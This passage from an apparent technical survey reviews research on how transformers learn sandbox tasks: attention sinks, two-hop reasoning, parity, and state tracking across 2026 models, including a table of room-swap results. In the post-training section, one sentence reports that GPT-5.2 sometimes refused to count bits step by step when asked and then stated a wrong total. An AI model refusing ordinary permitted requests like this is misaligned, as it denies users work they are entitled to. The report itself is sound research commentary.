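In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward network learned the Markov chain and the attention head learned to copy after triggers. At all other characters, the head had nothing useful to add, but its attention weights still had to add up to 1. Attending to ordinary characters would have disturbed the prediction, so the head attended to the start marker, whose vector shrank during training.

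The two changes reinforce each other. The smaller the marker's vector, the safer it is to attend to, and the more attention the marker receives, the more training shrinks its vector. In a simplified version of the network with the vector held small, the attention score α of the marker grows over training time t as

dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), so α ≈ ½ ln t.

The theory predicts that the score rises by about 1.15 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It also predicts that all characters without a copying task eventually give the marker nearly the same score.

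Guo and colleagues looked for these patterns in two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters. One head of Llama 2 attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on computer code. Switching this head off made predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia text. In saved copies of OLMo from different stages of training, attention to the sink tokens in one layer rose quickly to over 90 per cent while their vectors shrank. The scores given to the sinks also became nearly identical, as predicted. The evidence for logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

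This tests several separate predictions from the sandbox, so it is more demanding than finding a similar-looking attention pattern. The check is still narrow, since the researchers chose the Llama head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, and they used a single short prompt about summer and winter to follow OLMo through training. In the sandbox, sinks disappeared when they replaced softmax, the function that makes attention weights add up to 1. They cite separate research in which a similar change prevented sinks in language models of up to one billion parameters.

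### Topics, chains of facts and moving objects

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, studied a sandbox without grammar. Its texts come from a topic model, in which each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own word frequencies. They showed, with proofs and with experiments on synthetic data and Wikipedia, that words from the same topic get more similar vectors and, on average, attend to one another more. This transfer is modest because it concerns which words occur together, not sentence structure.

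Two-hop reasoning requires combining two facts. Given "Alor is a species in the genus Bem" and "the genus Bem belongs to the family Cade", a model should place Alor in the family Cade. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters could do this, but adding a second, unrelated pair of facts halved the probability it gave to the right answer, as one would expect if it were guessing between the two families.

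They then trained a three-layer transformer on strings with five such chains. Over roughly the first 400 steps, it learned to guess among the five final symbols. It could rule out the middle symbols because each occurs once at the end of one fact and once at the start of another, and the contributions from these two occurrences cancelled. After about 800 steps, its answers abruptly became perfect. Its first layer linked each symbol to the one before it, its second layer found Bem from Alor, and its third found Cade from Bem.

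If Llama was stuck at the guessing stage, a little training on prompts with one distracting chain should teach it a method that works with any number of chains. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 such prompts, and it then gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. Llama's behaviour matched the prediction, but other methods of linking the facts would pass the same test, and they didn't trace the steps inside Llama to see which one it used.

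Models can also solve tasks in ways that the corresponding sandbox would not suggest. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle ordinary English descriptions of things being put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a record after each change or working through the changes layer by layer. For removals they relied on a general "suppress this" tag, which caused predictable errors.

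By contrast, the language models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations combined them in pairs. A model can often find an object in a story by collecting the few sentences that mention it, but to track a shuffle it must combine every step. We may therefore learn little about how models follow a story from a mechanism found with permutations.

### PARITY and state tracking in 2026

Large models can still fail simple sandbox tasks. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (January 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 made mistakes on the parity of 11000 and on whether an 11-character bracket string was balanced. The paper measures the size up to which a model makes no errors, which can be small even when average accuracy is high. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 98.6 per cent of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, but it was error-free only up to 42.

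Written reasoning makes a large difference on harder tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (May 2026) tested whether models could follow chains of equivalences, such as A equals B and B equals C. At the largest problem size, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error rate above 90 per cent without its reasoning mode and about 1 per cent with it. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, also had an error rate of about 1 per cent.

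*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Jeonghoon Lee, 2026) is the most recent comparison of state tracking. Five people start in five rooms, pairs of them swap rooms, and the model has to say where everyone ends up. This is another form of the task with five shuffled cups. The table gives the number of correct answers on five documents with 1,000 swaps each, from tests between 12 and 18 November 2026. In the last column, the model only listed who swapped in each line, and an ordinary program applied the swaps.

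| Model | Reasoning alone | Model plus program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters | 0 | 5 |

With only five documents, a difference between four and five is not meaningful. A score of one may not mean much either, because in one document everyone happened to end up in their original room. But the gap between the models with five and those with none is too large to be chance. The last column shows that the failing models could read the swaps but had trouble combining them. Lee works for the company whose method was being tested. A simple text-matching rule also read these uniform sentences perfectly, so the method's success does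 not show that it would work on less regular text.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), also from November, tests how performance depends on the way variables change. The easiest tasks assign each variable a value only once, and the next level allows new values. Harder tasks change a variable using its own value, as in x = x + 5, and the hardest assign one variable to another, as in a swap. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels. On the other two, they got worse as the sequences grew, and accuracy fell almost to zero on the hardest problems. These results are compatible with the perfect scores on 1,000 swaps, because the benchmark includes problems with up to 64,000 changes.

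The Lorem Ipsum experiment remains the main evidence on long exact copying in large pretrained models. It tested models from 2024, so it does not show how well 2026 models copy such text.

### Scale and mixed data

Liu and colleagues warn in *Sandbox for the Blackbox* against using limits for very long inputs to judge what models can do in practice. In Lee's tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, correctly tracked two rearrangements of five items in only 3 of 100 cases. It usually repeated the second rearrangement as its answer. Two rearrangements are far too few for the circuit limit to matter, so the model must have failed for another reason.

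Size alone doesn't reliably remove the failures. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters showed the forward preference, although the largest models were better at backward tasks. The models with 397 and 550 billion parameters got none of the room swaps right by reasoning alone.

Mixed training data can change which abilities a model develops. Training only on backward copying strongly pushes a small transformer to learn it, but a language model may not learn it if its training data rarely requires it. Results from the Bigram-Backcopy task may have transferred so well because the task is itself a small mixture. Its attention head is useful on some characters and useless on others, just as the Llama head was useful on code but not on Wikipedia. If the head had been useful on every character, training would not have pushed it to produce a sink.

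The difference between sandbox tasks and ordinary training text does not fully explain why transformers struggle with state tracking, at least when they are trained on this task alone. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tracking as computer code that changes variables and sometimes prints their values, then trained networks on it with ordinary next-token prediction. Transformers still failed, while some recurrent networks succeeded.

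### Tokenisation and post-training

The theory of PARITY treats every bit as a separate symbol, but a large model may receive 11000 as one or two tokens. It then has to work out how many ones each token contains before it can compute parity. An error could come from that step, so it isn't good evidence about sensitivity. Veitsman and colleagues avoided the problem by putting spaces between characters so that each became one token. In the Lorem Ipsum test, Llama and Qwen split the text differently but had nearly the same proportion of ambiguous tokens, so tokenisation probably had little effect on where the errors began.

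Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change how a model approaches a task without changing what its architecture can do. The instruction-tuned models in *Born a Transformer* wrote computer programs to solve the tasks until the prompt told them not to, so a user who allowed code might see no failure. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (February 2026) gives an example of the opposite effect. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 sometimes refused to count bits step by step when asked, and it got a 25-bit majority task wrong after stating a total without showing the count. Majority has low sensitivity and is easy according to C-RASP, so the theory did not predict this error.

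Training can also make a model's steps more efficient. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (February 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers beat newer Qwen3 models on three tasks that require combining steps. Its written solutions were much shorter, including those for PARITY.

### Written steps and accumulated errors

Of all these differences, written intermediate steps have the clearest effect. Without them, the 27-billion-parameter model tracked two rearrangements correctly in 3 of 100 cases. When it could write out its steps, it got 96 right, and it made no mistakes in tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. These results fit the proofs about chain of thought.

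Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 30 reasoning tokens per room swap, with medians of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. Nemotron 3 Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens before answering on every document with 1,000 swaps, so its score of zero does not show whether it could solve the task with a higher limit.

Errors also accumulate over the steps. If errors are independent and each step is 99.9 per cent accurate, a model gets 1,000 consecutive steps right only 37 per cent of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model tracked every state correctly in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 rearrangements, but in only 1 of 4 sequences of 256.

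An external program applies changes without error, but it still depends on the model to read them correctly. In one of Lee's tests, a small model with a trained reader passed its changes to such a program. The reader read every event correctly in 298 of 299 sequences, each about 43,700 events long. In the remaining sequence it misread event 278, and the program's record was wrong from there to the end.
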